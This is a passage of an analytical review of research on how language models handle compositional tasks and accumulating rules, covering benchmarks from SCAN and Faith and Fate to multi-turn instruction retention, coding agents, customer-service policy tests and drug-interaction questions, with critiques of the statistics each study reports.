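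The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of search. Its rules stay the same as the stack grows, and a simple procedure gives each correct move, so extra disks mainly add more steps where a model can make a mistake. Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks, has shorter solutions but many possible moves at each step. The Blocks World prompt asked for the fewest possible moves, which is far harder than finding any solution, but the checker accepted any valid solution. Jain and Wetter's sample scheduling prompt similarly asks for the shortest schedule, but the verifier checks only that the schedule is valid.

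### Guessing instead of searching

The drop in reasoning near the point of collapse is harder to dismiss, because it also appears in a test with one-word answers and no impossible questions. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) gave models an artificial grammar and a string of symbols and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. Each grammar is a list of replacement rules. One rule might replace S with A followed by B, and others might replace A and B with further pairs or with final symbols.

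The rules are possible steps, so a model has to find a combination of them that yields the string, or show that none exists, rather than satisfy every rule. A string of five symbols can be split into nested pairs in 14 ways, and a string of ten in 4,862. Standard algorithms avoid trying each split by reusing their results for shorter pieces. Their work still grows with the number of rules and with the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long takes eight times the work.

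The benchmark has 200 grammars with up to 500 rules of each kind and strings of up to 50 symbols. Guessing would be right half the time. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall accuracy of the eight models, 70.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 53.9%. Accuracy dropped quickly at string lengths between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model, and every model came close to guessing on the largest grammars. Petty and colleagues ran the OpenAI models in April and May 2025, so the scores reflect models available then.

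They then used GPT-5 to classify the written reasoning of three GPT-4.1 models. On short strings, the models often tried to derive the string from the rules. As strings grew longer, they switched to rough arguments about whether the string looked likely. One model correctly rejected a string, but its reason was that the string lacked a symbol that does not occur in the grammar. The amount of reasoning peaked on short strings, at about a tenth of the allowance, and then fell, although the correct method needs more steps for longer strings.

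OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so Petty and colleagues infer from the token counts alone that these models also began to guess. The models might instead have used fewer tokens because some strings have a short disproof, for instance if no rule allows the first symbol in that position. But short disproofs would not explain why these models' accuracy also fell towards 50% as the strings and grammars grew.

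## Mastering the parts without mastering the combination

The rules in a RELIC grammar are easy to apply one at a time but hard to combine. On many other tasks, a model could similarly get each step right in isolation but fail when it has to combine the steps in a new way. Researchers call the ability to combine mastered parts in new ways compositional generalisation.

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested this ability with SCAN, an artificial language of 20,910 short commands that a neural network has to translate into actions. For example, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni trained small networks, of a kind then common in machine translation, on commands that combined "walk", "run" and "look" with words such as "twice" and "left". "Jump" appeared in training only by itself. The networks learned to translate "jump", and their training included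 "twice" with other verbs, but the best network correctly translated only 1.2% of the longer commands containing "jump", such as "jump twice". When the test commands were instead chosen at random, so that every word had appeared in many combinations during training, the best network translated 99.8% correctly.

The network had learned the parts almost perfectly, so multiplying small error rates cannot explain its score of 1.2%, and it must have failed to combine them. More examples helped. After training on eight combined commands with "jump", a network got 38% of the others right, and after 32 it got 88%. Lake and Baroni concede that a network that has only seen "jump" alone may have no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. A follow-up described in *Compositionality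 decomposed* (2019) avoided the problem by rearranging familiar words into new phrases such as "jump around right", and the networks still did not learn to combine them systematically.

### The compositionality gap

The same question arises for language models with facts. "When was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?" takes two steps: the architect was Jørn Utzon, and Utzon was born in 1918. A model may answer both steps correctly when asked separately but get the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens and named it the compositionality gap:

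compositionality gap = two-step questions answered wrongly ÷ two-step questions whose steps are both answered correctly alone

Suppose a model can recall 80% of the facts needed for the first step and 80% of those needed for the second, and recalling one doesn't affect its chance of recalling the other. It can then recall both facts for 640 of 1,000 two-step questions, so the independence prediction is 640 correct answers. If it answers only 480 correctly, it has failed on 160 questions for which it can recall both facts, and the gap is 160/640, or 25%. The other 360 failures come from missing facts and don't count towards the gap.

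This calculation assumes that a model either knows a fact or doesn't. If its answers vary between attempts, ordinary errors can look like a gap. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of getting any step right on each attempt. A tester asks each step once and keeps the questions for which both answers were correct. To answer the combined question, the model has to get both steps right again, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The tester would measure a gap of 36%, although combining the steps caused no additional errors. To rule this out, the tester has to ask the separate steps again and compare the success rate on the combined question with the product of the new success rates on the steps.

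### Multiplication as a graph of small steps

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, asked whether language models work through a task step by step or assemble answers from fragments they saw in training. They represented each task as a computation graph, in which each node is a value the method produces and arrows lead from that value to the steps that use it. To calculate 7 × 49 by the school method, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6. Then 7 × 4 is 28, adding the carried 6 gives 34, and writing the 3 after 34 gives 343. Numbers with more digits make the graph deeper, with longer chains of steps, and wider, with more values to track at once.

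"Faith and Fate" tested models between January and May 2023 on multiplication, on logic grids like those in ZebraLogic, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without choosing two adjacent numbers. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell to almost zero as the problems grew. This decline alone is weak evidence that the models fail at combining steps, because small errors in individual steps could also produce it. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by the school method takes roughly 20 small steps, and a model that got each step right 97.4% of the time, with independent errors, would also score about 59%.

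The training experiments are harder to explain that way. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it had trained on but did very badly on larger ones. Training on fully worked solutions, for products of up to three by two digits, had the same result. Multiplying three digits by three takes nine single-digit products, compared with six for three by two. If small errors were the only problem, a model that got 99% of the smaller problems right should have got about 98.5% of the larger ones right. GPT-3 had evidently not learned a procedure that it could extend. Results on the logic grids were also good up to the trained size of four by four and poor beyond it.

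Dziri and colleagues propose that models match fragments of the graph to fragments seen in training. For multiplication and the number-choosing task, they took each value in a model's working, together with all the steps leading to it, and counted how often the same fragment appeared in the training data. Fragments from problems the model got right appeared there much more often. This is a correlation, and common fragments may also be easier, but it fits the failure on larger problems. Models also learned shortcuts that give part of an answer. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get the final 3 in 343 from 7 × 9 without working out the rest.

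The study also sorted the errors in the models' written working into three types:

- A local error is a wrong step from correct inputs, such as 7 × 9 = 64.
- A propagation error is a correct step from wrong inputs. After 7 × 9 = 64, joining 34 and 4 gives 344.
- A restoration error is a correct value that does not follow from the working, such as writing 35 for the carried sum and then giving 343 as the answer.

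Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models could perform single steps but could not combine them. However, one early mistake makes every later value that depends on it wrong, so a model that combined steps perfectly but occasionally slipped on one would also make more propagation errors than local ones.

Restoration errors, which are correct results that follow mistakes in the working, are better evidence for their account. When models multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of their correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working. A mistake in the school method almost always changes the result, so the models must have found most of these answers in some other way, perhaps by recalling them. Restoration errors are weaker evidence in the logic grids, because a guess in a four-house puzzle is right a quarter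 of the time.

### What reasoning training changed

Dziri and colleagues also argue mathematically that failure is close to certain on long enough tasks. Let sₙ be the chance that a model's result is correct after n steps, ε the chance of an error at each step, and c the highest chance that a wrong result becomes correct again at the next step. Then:

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) · sₙ₋₁ + c

If the error rate ε is 1% per step and the chance of recovery c is zero, the limit after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This is again the multiplication of errors, which can happen without any failure to combine the steps. The argument predicts near-certain failure only if c is much smaller than ε. That assumption was reasonable for models that wrote each step only once, since they could recover only by luck. A model that checks and corrects its work has a higher c. As n grows, the limit approaches c/(c + ε),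 so if c were 9% and ε were still 1%, it would level off at 90%.

The scores from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to models trained to reason at length. Several later models solve nearly all the ZebraLogic grids. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared two ways of training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. With supervised training, in which the model imitates worked solutions, it again did well on problems of the sizes it had practised, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own solutions and training favours those with correct answers, carried over better to larger problems. GPT-3's failure to go beyond its training sizes may be partly due to the supervised training that Dziri and colleagues used.

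### New combinations that models can handle

Although GPT-4 multiplied badly, it could combine some skills in ways it had probably never seen. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) lists 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. The model must use k randomly chosen skills together in a few sentences about one randomly chosen topic.

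One prompt asked for three sentences about duelling that combined a metaphor, everyday physics, a self-serving bias and a statistical syllogism (an argument from what is true of most members of a group). GPT-4 wrote a duellist's boast that called the duel a dance with steel and said victory was as certain as an object's fall. The duellist claimed to be nimble because most duellists of that reputation are, and said that only uneven ground could cause a defeat. The boast was one sentence too long, but GPT-4 corrected this when asked to check it. When Yu and colleagues answered four-skill prompts themselves, they took more than seven minutes on average.

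With 101 skills and 100 topics, the number of possible prompts grows from about 17 million at k = 3 to 7.9 billion at k = 5. Using estimates of how often the skills and topics occur in training text, Yu and colleagues calculated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers at k = 5, and most of them at k = 6, contained a combination absent from its training data. They found no similar evidence for any other model at the time, and most models already struggled at k = 3.

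Copying whole passages cannot explain GPT-4's answers on Skill-Mix. But there are only 5,050 possible pairs of skills, and GPT-4 had probably seen many of them, so it may have built the new combinations from familiar pairs. The skills have to appear in the same text, but they don't depend on one another the way steps in a multiplication do, where a wrong carry makes the rest of the calculation wrong. Skill-Mix is good evidence that a model can meet new sets of requirements together, but weaker evidence that it can carry out a new sequence of dependent steps. The main graders were GPT-4 itself and Llama 2, with human spot checks.

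### Training on separate skills or on whole tasks

The main experiment by He and colleagues, published in September 2026, tested dependent steps directly. Its tasks use data structures, the standard ways programs store information. In a single-step task, the model might start with the list [1, 2, 3] and insert 4 at position 2, counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task adds two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. If the model puts the 4 in the wrong place in the first step, the final list will be wrong even if it makes no other mistake.

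They trained one copy of the model only on single steps and another only on combined tasks, for the same number of training rounds and with a reward only for a correct final answer. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the tests went up to 30. There were three kinds of combined task:

- In the simplest, the model repeated one operation, insertion.
- In the second, it had to switch between insertion and deletion.
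- In the third, it split a list into smaller and smaller pieces, calculated four totals for each piece and merged the results.

Training on single steps improved performance on those steps, but it helped only marginally when the model had to repeat insertions and little or not at all when it had to switch operations. Training on combined tasks improved performance on both the combined tasks and the single steps. Two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same pattern on the switching tasks. The two kinds of training differed most on the third kind of task. Both copies of Qwen did the separate steps of that task almost perfectly, but as lists grew, the copy trained on those steps soon fell to near zero on the whole task, while the copy trained on combined tasks did much better.

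A near-zero score on the whole task may reflect errors multiplying across steps rather than a failure to combine them. For a list of n numbers, the third task takes 5n − 3 steps, or 147 for a list of 30. A model that got each step right 98% of the time would finish only about 5% of such lists. Comparing the two copies is more informative. If they are equally good at single steps, multiplying errors would give them the same score on whole tasks, yet their scores differed widely. Some of that difference may come from extra practice, since the copies had equal numbers of training rounds but each combined task in the first two experiments contained five to ten operations. Small differences in single-step accuracy also compound. Over 30 steps, 99.5% accuracy per step gives 86% accuracy on the whole task, while 98% gives 55%.

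He and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation that involves no failure to combine at all. It assumes that a model handles a step equally well alone and inside a longer task. Then:

failure rate on the whole task ≤ C · error rate on single steps

C measures how poorly the practice steps cover the situations that arise during the whole task, and it is at least as large as the number of steps. An extreme case shows why coverage matters. Suppose a task consists of 20 different insertions, and a model always gets 19 right and one wrong. It scores 95% on single steps but completes no whole tasks, because every whole task includes the insertion it cannot do. If its errors were unrelated, it would complete 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of whole tasks.

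In the third kind of task, the model also has to decide which branch to work on next and retrieve earlier results when it merges them. Single-step practice involves no such decisions, so a model may master every listed skill and still lack the skill of managing the sequence. This can reasonably be called a failure to combine, but the remedy is to train sequence management like any other skill. Combined training helped only modestly when new tasks needed operations the model had never practised.

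A small test with software tools had a similar result. A model trained on requests that needed one tool call did not generalize well to requests that needed several, while a model trained on requests that needed several handled both kinds. The calls could be as simple as looking up the weather in different cities, so the first model may just have learned to stop after one call.

### Less reasoning for each task

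A model can also do worse on a part because it puts less effort into it. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) put several independent questions from the same test into one prompt, so the model only had to answer each one and list the answers. They had first asked each question alone three times and kept those that the model answered correctly every time. They then measured accuracy on the questions asked alone again, in separate runs, to avoid mistaking lucky answers for reliable ones.

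On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy per question fell by about seven percentage points when ten questions appeared in the same prompt. That accuracy was therefore at most about 93%, and if errors were independent, the model would get all ten right in no more than 48% of prompts. Compounding errors cannot explain why accuracy on individual questions fell.

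The models were not running out of room, since on most of the tests fewer than 1% of responses reached the length limit. They wrote less reasoning for each question. If T(k) is the number of reasoning tokens for a question when k questions share the prompt, then approximately:

T(k) / T(1) = kᵐ

The median value of m across the open models and tests was −0.54, so the models used about 29% as much reasoning on a question in a group of ten as on the same question alone. Reasoning fell by a similar proportion for easy and hard questions. Easy questions had been getting more reasoning than they needed, but the models failed much more often on questions that needed long reasoning.

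To check whether shorter reasoning could cause such failures, Li and colleagues asked questions one at a time and cut off the reasoning at the length it had reached when the questions were grouped. Accuracy fell even further than it had in the groups, and the drop was again largest on questions that needed long reasoning. This supports their explanation, although cutting reasoning off abruptly is harsher than letting a model write less on its own.

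The effect varied greatly between models. This table gives results for all the GPQA-Diamond questions, including those that the models often failed alone:

| Model | Accuracy alone | In groups of six | Change in tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 49.1% | 23.6% | −80.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.5% | 51.8% | −67.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.2% | 79.2% | −36.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 88.7% | −18.2% |

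Claude lost less than one point here, compared with seven in the stricter test. The groups were smaller, and scores have less room to fall on questions that a model often fails alone. For a leading model in late 2026, the effect is therefore real but can be slight. On two tests that needed little reasoning, most models scored higher when questions came in groups of six. The exception was a DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen3 8B, which lost about two points on one test and fell from 81.5% to 28.6% on the other, where it often broke the required answer format.

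Training seems to affect how well a model copes with shorter reasoning. Li and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 3 7B from three stages of training. All three shortened their reasoning by similar amounts, but the version from the final stage, after reinforcement learning, lost much less accuracy. It also helped to group questions by how much accuracy dropped when they were asked together. With the least affected questions in large groups and the most affected in small groups or alone, the models used 43% fewer tokens on average with no loss of accuracy, excluding one test where nearly every question had to be asked alone.

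Because the questions were independent, these results show an effect of load rather than a failure to combine. They also make the evidence for such failures elsewhere harder to interpret. A model that reasons less about each step of a long task than about the same step alone can fall short of the independence prediction without any special difficulty in joining the steps. Li and colleagues did not test dependent steps, so it is unknown how much of the compositionality gap this could explain.

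The clearest failures to combine skills are still those of the SCAN networks and of GPT-3 on problems larger than its training examples. In both cases, performance was nearly perfect on familiar material and collapsed outside it. Both used supervised training. He and colleagues have the best evidence for models trained by reinforcement learning, but a lack of practice and accumulated errors could explain much of it. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, still describe current models as unreliable at combining familiar skills, and use a surrounding program to split long tasks. A decisive test would give a model each step alone, with the same inputs and amount of reasoning as in the full task, and check whether the full task still failed more often than the error rates on the separate steps predicted.

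## Rules that must hold through a conversation or an agent's task

In most of the tests described so far, every constraint arrives in one prompt and applies to one answer. In a conversation, constraints can arrive over many messages. A user may ask for short replies in the first message and still expect them thirty messages later, after adding other rules and changing the subject. An agent may have to apply a company's refund policy after a dozen database searches.

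A chatbot's model normally receives the whole conversation each time it writes a reply, so an early rule stays in its input unless the conversation exceeds the model's maximum input length. But the model still has to find the rule among everything written since, and follow it along with any later rules while working on something else.

### Finding a rule and obeying it

In *MMMT-IF*, Epstein, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the first of these difficulties from the others. Their 71 chats run for up to 20 turns. The user asks questions about images and, between questions, adds rules for all later answers, such as starting every sentence with the letter S, writing no more than four sentences, or including the word "like". Up to six rules accumulate, and a program checks each one.

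Averaged over three models, the per-constraint rate fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Only one rule applies at the first turn and usually six apply late in the chat, so the fall reflects both a longer conversation and more rules. Epstein and colleagues then added a copy of all the current rules at the end of the input, which did not change the number of rules that applied.

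| Model | Per-constraint rate, rules scattered through the chat | Rules also repeated at the end | Share of misses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% | 50% |

The reported average gain is 22.3 percentage points. Claude followed almost every rule once the rules were repeated together at the end, so most of its misses probably came from failing to retrieve them. Gemini still missed a quarter of the rules even when it no longer had to find them. But repeating the rules also emphasizes them, so the experiment may overstate how much of the problem is retrieval.

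The models were also inconsistent. Epstein and colleagues requested four answers at every turn. All four met every rule in 11% of turns for GPT-4o and Gemini and 28% for Claude. Repeating the rules raised the average from 16% to 43%. Human annotators followed 94% of the rules, though rewriting an answer to fit them took about ten minutes.

These models date from 2024, and other tests from that year show the same pattern. Kutomanov cites Multi-IF, which adds one rule at the second turn and another at the third. The score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 0.877 to 0.707 over the three turns, and models increasingly broke rules they had followed earlier.

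### Fifty turns with the same rules

To measure the effect of time without adding rules, a tester can set all the rules at the start and keep them fixed. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) did this in some of the conversations in *SEQUOR* and varied the rules in others. They extracted 1,446 rules from real chatbot conversations, including a ban on pronouns and a demand for snarky replies. Simulated users then asked 11 models 50 questions per conversation, and a model judge checked each reply against every rule in force.

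The table shows how many percentage points the joint success rate fell between the first turn and the last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the best model overall.

| Rules in the conversation | Average loss, 11 models | Loss, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26 points | 10.5 points |
| Three, given at the start | 38 points | 24 points |
| One at the start, then a second and third at ten-turn intervals | 65 points | 40 points |
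| One at a time, replaced every ten turns | 23 points | 11.5 points |
| A random mixture of additions and replacements | 27 points | 9 points |

These losses are in percentage points. A fall from 90% to 64% would be 26 points, but 29% of the starting rate. Canaverde and colleagues summarise the results as a loss of over 11% with one rule and over 38% with several. The first figure is close to the best model's loss and the second to the average for all models, so comparing them exaggerates the effect of extra rules. When the same models are compared, the average loss in points was about 1.4 times as large with three rules as with one, and Gemini's was 2.3 times as large.

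The 65-point loss may also partly reflect the number of rules, because those conversations start with one rule and end with three. But even with the same number of rules in force, models did worse after the third rule was added than in conversations where all three applied from the start. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier rules or working out how the new one fits with them.

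When a new rule replaced the old one, compliance returned to its first-turn level, even after 40 turns. It then fell faster than it had at the start, which suggests that the accumulated text still does some harm.

Some models may not have seen the opening rule in later turns, because the test dropped the oldest text when a conversation exceeded a model's maximum input. This may explain part of GPT-oss-120B's 35.5-point loss, since its conversations with one rule averaged 95,000 tokens and varied widely in length. It cannot explain Gemini's losses, because Gemini accepts more than a million tokens. It also cannot explain the losses in the random mixture, where the user had stated every active rule within the previous 15 turns.

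In a check on answers written to satisfy a rule, the judge also proved too strict, wrongly failing 11.5% of them. A perfect model would therefore score about 88% with one rule and, if the judge's errors were independent, about 69% with three. These errors lower scores throughout a conversation but do not readily explain why scores fall over time.

### Following a format while solving a problem

A model can also break a rule given in the same prompt. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, took 90 prompts from IFEval, each with a writing task and a format rule, and added more work to each prompt. The table shows the share of responses that followed the format rule, as judged by a program.

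| Added work | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| One trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| A news article to summarise | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

Rules about the end or overall layout of a response suffered most. With one arithmetic problem added, DeepSeek's success rate at ending with a set phrase fell by 50 percentage points, as did Llama's at writing JSON, though each figure comes from only six prompts. Bans on commas or particular words held up well. Mittal attributes the difference to the fact that a ban is relevant at every word, while a closing phrase becomes relevant only after the model has written hundreds of tokens.

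The wording of the prompts is another possible explanation. They give the writing task and its rule, followed by an additional question. A model could reasonably end the essay with the required phrase and answer the arithmetic problem below it, but the program would record a failure because the phrase no longer ends the response. The same ambiguity affects a rule requiring JSON, but matters much less for a ban on commas if the extra answer is a short calculation.

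Format rules also lowered accuracy on the added task. When a rule applied, o4-mini's accuracy on a single arithmetic problem fell from 93.3% to 85.9%, DeepSeek's from 87.8% to 84.4% and Llama's from 94.4% to 83.3%. On multiple-choice questions, the three models' accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points.

In Mittal's most striking result, o4-mini's score fell from 93% on one problem without a format rule to 27% on three problems with a format rule. Mittal did not test three problems without a rule, so the effect of the rule is unknown. The model also scored 53.7% with five problems, which is hard to explain if adding problems simply lowers the score. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, which treats the last number in a response as the answer. A correct calculation would be marked wrong if the required format put another number after it.

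In a smaller experiment, Mittal combined several rules. With five rules and no arithmetic problems, the joint success rate was 55% for o4-mini, 65% for DeepSeek and 95% for Llama. Adding three problems lowered it to 32.5% for o4-mini and 75% for Llama but left DeepSeek at 65%. A closing reminder to follow all the formatting instructions raised joint success by only 2 to 6 points on average. Reminders seemed to help far more in the main experiment, where compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, but those prompts also dropped the original writing task, which left the model with less to do.

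### The standing instructions of real agents

Agents face these difficulties together, because their instructions are long and their rules often depend on what happens during the task. The 707 prompts that Qi and colleagues collected average 1,723 words, and each combines an agent's system prompt with a user's request. Among 15 models available by early 2025, o1-mini met the largest share of individual constraints, 59.8%. The open model QwQ-32B had the highest rate of meeting every constraint in a prompt, 27.2%. GPT-4o met 58.5% of individual constraints, compared with 87% in IFEval.

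If o1-mini's failures on individual constraints were independent, it would meet every constraint in about 0.2% of prompts, given an average of 11.9 constraints per prompt. It met them all in 26.9%. Much of this gap probably comes from averaging over easy and hard prompts. Every model's joint success rate was close to zero on prompts of more than 6,000 words. Success generally fell as the number of constraints and the length of the prompt increased, but the comparison does not separate the two effects.

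The kind of constraint mattered too. The model o1-mini met 60% of the constraints that a prompt stated plainly, 43% of those about tools and 38% of those that applied only under some condition. In most tool errors, a model used a forbidden tool or left out a required one. About a quarter of the prompts also contained rules about other rules, and models did worst when such a rule told them to follow only one of several constraints.

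To find out why models failed to follow conditional constraints, Qi and colleagues removed the conditions from the constraints a model had missed and tested it again. The model then followed more than 30% of them, and the researchers attribute those original failures to the model misjudging whether the condition held. It might have followed some of these constraints on a second attempt anyway, so the share of failures caused by such misjudgments could be lower. The remaining failures suggest that models often miss such rules even when they have no condition to check.

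### Structural requirements that break working software

In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) followed coding agents through whole tasks, whereas Qi and colleagues scored single replies. Starting from an empty folder, each agent had to build a backend, the part of a web application that stores data and answers requests. The application always had the same 19 operations, such as publishing an article or adding a comment, and only the structural requirements varied.

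The easiest version specified only the web framework the agent had to use. Harder versions added as many as three more requirements: dividing the code into four layers, using a particular database, and reaching that database through a particular library. A program sent 32 requests to the finished application and made 291 checks on the replies. A run succeeded only if it passed every check and met every structural requirement.

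| Model and agent software | No added requirement | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 66.7% | 41.7% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 62.5% | 47.2% | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent | 58.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent | 45.8% | 25.0% | 13.5% | 6.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 41.7% | 41.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |

Eight combinations of model and agent software passed more than half of the checks in the easiest version. Their average joint success rate fell from about 51% to 17% when all three requirements applied, and their average share of checks passed fell by 30 percentage points. Kimi and GPT-5.2 did better with three requirements than with two, but each of their figures comes from only 12 runs.

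The agents seldom failed because they ignored the structural requirements. When Dente and colleagues stopped penalising violations of those requirements, the average fall shrank only from 30 points to 28. Usually, a failed application started correctly but gave wrong replies, often because the agent had written a faulty database query. The requirements interact here as they do in essays and schedules. A database requirement changes how the agent must write every operation that reads or saves data, so the agent can obey it and break something else.

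For the same reason, the type of requirement predicts the share of checks passed better than the number of requirements does. Requiring the PostgreSQL database lowered that share by 19 points, and requiring the simpler SQLite lowered it by 14. Requiring layered code lowered it by 9 points, and requiring the access library lowered it by less than 2. In a separate test, agents had to restore missing features to existing applications with a similar structure. Only GPT-5.2 succeeded in more than half of its runs, so agents also have difficulty when they start from existing code.

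### Company policies in customer service

The best-known tests of whether a model follows a policy are the τ-bench family, developed by the customer-service company Sierra. The model must follow a written policy while it talks to a simulated customer and changes records with software tools. In the second version, τ²-bench, some tasks require the model to refuse a request and others require it to make the right change, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026). Scores on the original airline test are unreliable, since Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists faults in 24 of the test's 50 tasks.

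Models have nearly solved parts of the later version. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) left out that version's telecom tasks because the best published score was already above 98%. Sierra then made the policies harder to find and combine in a banking test released in March 2026. The test, described in Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, has 698 documents, and a task draws on an average of 18.6 of them. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and asks for a higher credit limit. The policies for these requests interact, so the agent has to handle them in the right order, and it must later refuse a claim that contradicts policy.

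At launch, GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of the tasks on the first attempt. Giving the agent the relevant documents raised the best score only to about 40%. As in the chats about images, finding the rules was part of the problem, but the agent still failed most tasks when it had them. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% while finding the documents itself. It passed 20.6% of the tasks on all four attempts, far above the 2% expected if the attempts were independent, so it passed some tasks reliably and others rarely or never. In a more recent ranking, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max led with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3.

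Neither Sierra nor Artificial Analysis breaks these scores down by the number of rules that apply to a task. The banking test also requires searching hundreds of documents and taking longer sequences of actions, so the difference between the telecom and banking scores is weak evidence about the effect of adding rules.

Other tests from late 2026 show which parts of a policy an agent fails to follow. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) includes 165 tasks with at least one prohibition, such as a ban on changing a particular record. Over 16 model runs, agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of attempts but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. In nearly three-quarters of the failed attempts, the agent broke no prohibition but missed another requirement, so a test that checked only for prohibited actions would have passed these attempts.

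An agent can also reach the right result by the wrong procedure. In the banking tasks of *CXBench* (2026), seven models achieved the right outcome in 94.3% of attempts overall, but only 5.7% of attempts had both the right outcome and the required process. In telecommunications and utilities, 26.4% met both requirements. One insurance rule, for instance, requires the agent to read a policy summary before checking whether the person reporting a claim has the authority to do so. Across all areas of business, 466 attempts had the right outcome but a faulty process. In 329 of them, only a model judge found the process faulty, so the gap depends heavily on its verdicts.

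It remains hard to say whether current agents fail more often as more rules apply. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) generated artificial policies of varying complexity and found that the number of databases an agent had to use made little difference, but this result doesn't show whether the number of rules matters.

*Context2Agent Bench* (2026) tests agents in a simulated airline whose policies change over time. When agents had all the current rules they needed, they resolved about seven in ten customer requests, but only about one in three once six or more outdated versions had accumulated. Policies that change often may be harder to apply even without the outdated versions, and smaller numbers of these did not always matter. On one hotel-refund request, agents with three or four outdated versions succeeded in all 14 attempts.

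## Patients with several medicines and several illnesses

No document lists the rules that apply to a particular patient, so a doctor or pharmacist has to work them out from the patient's medicines, illnesses, age and test results. If a record lists warfarin and a new antibiotic, a model has to recall that the two can interact, because the record usually gives only their names and doses. Clinical benchmarks therefore measure medical knowledge as well as the ability to handle many constraints, and when a model makes a mistake, it is often hard to tell which of the two it lacked.

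### From two drugs to six

Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, tried to measure how well models identify interactions as the number of drugs increases. They wrote 250 cases with two drugs, 250 with three, and 250 with four to six. They took the severity of each interaction from Lexidrug, a commercial drug reference, and three pharmacists reviewed every case. The ratings range from "no known interaction" through "monitor therapy" and "consider therapy modification" to "avoid combination". The three models tested were small or already dated when the study appeared in December 2025.

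| Model | Two drugs | Three drugs | Four to six drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.0% | 86.6% | 71.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 50.1% | 84.9% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 59.8% | 81.5% | 68.6% |

Every model did worst with two drugs, so the scores do not simply decline as drugs are added. This is because the question changed at each step. With two drugs, the model had to judge whether a proposed severity rating was correct. It could identify an interaction and still be wrong about whether the Lexidrug rating meant monitoring or a change of treatment. With three drugs, the model had to identify which of two drugs interacts with a named third. With four to six, it had to find the interacting pair in the list.

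The chance of guessing correctly also differs between tasks. It is 50% in the two-drug and three-drug tasks, so MedGemma's 50.1% with two drugs is no better than chance. A list of four drugs contains six pairs and a list of six contains 15, so a randomly chosen pair would be right between one time in six and one time in 15. At least half of the lists had only four drugs, so guessing would be right roughly 15% of the time overall.

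A standard correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. If a is its accuracy and g is the success rate of guessing, then:

share of cases known = (a − g) / (1 − g)

After the correction, GPT-4o-mini scores 73% with three drugs and about 66% with the longer lists. MedGemma rises from 70% to about 76%, and Llama 3 stays at about 63%. All three models have lower raw scores on the longer lists, but only GPT-4o-mini still declines after the correction. Blotske and colleagues conclude that performance generally falls as the number of drugs grows, but their data are too mixed to support this.

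The paper also contains some errors. The abstract names GPT-4o-mini as the most accurate model on the longer lists, although MedGemma scored almost nine points higher. The 95% confidence interval for Llama 3's 81.5% runs from 93.2% to 98.4%, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

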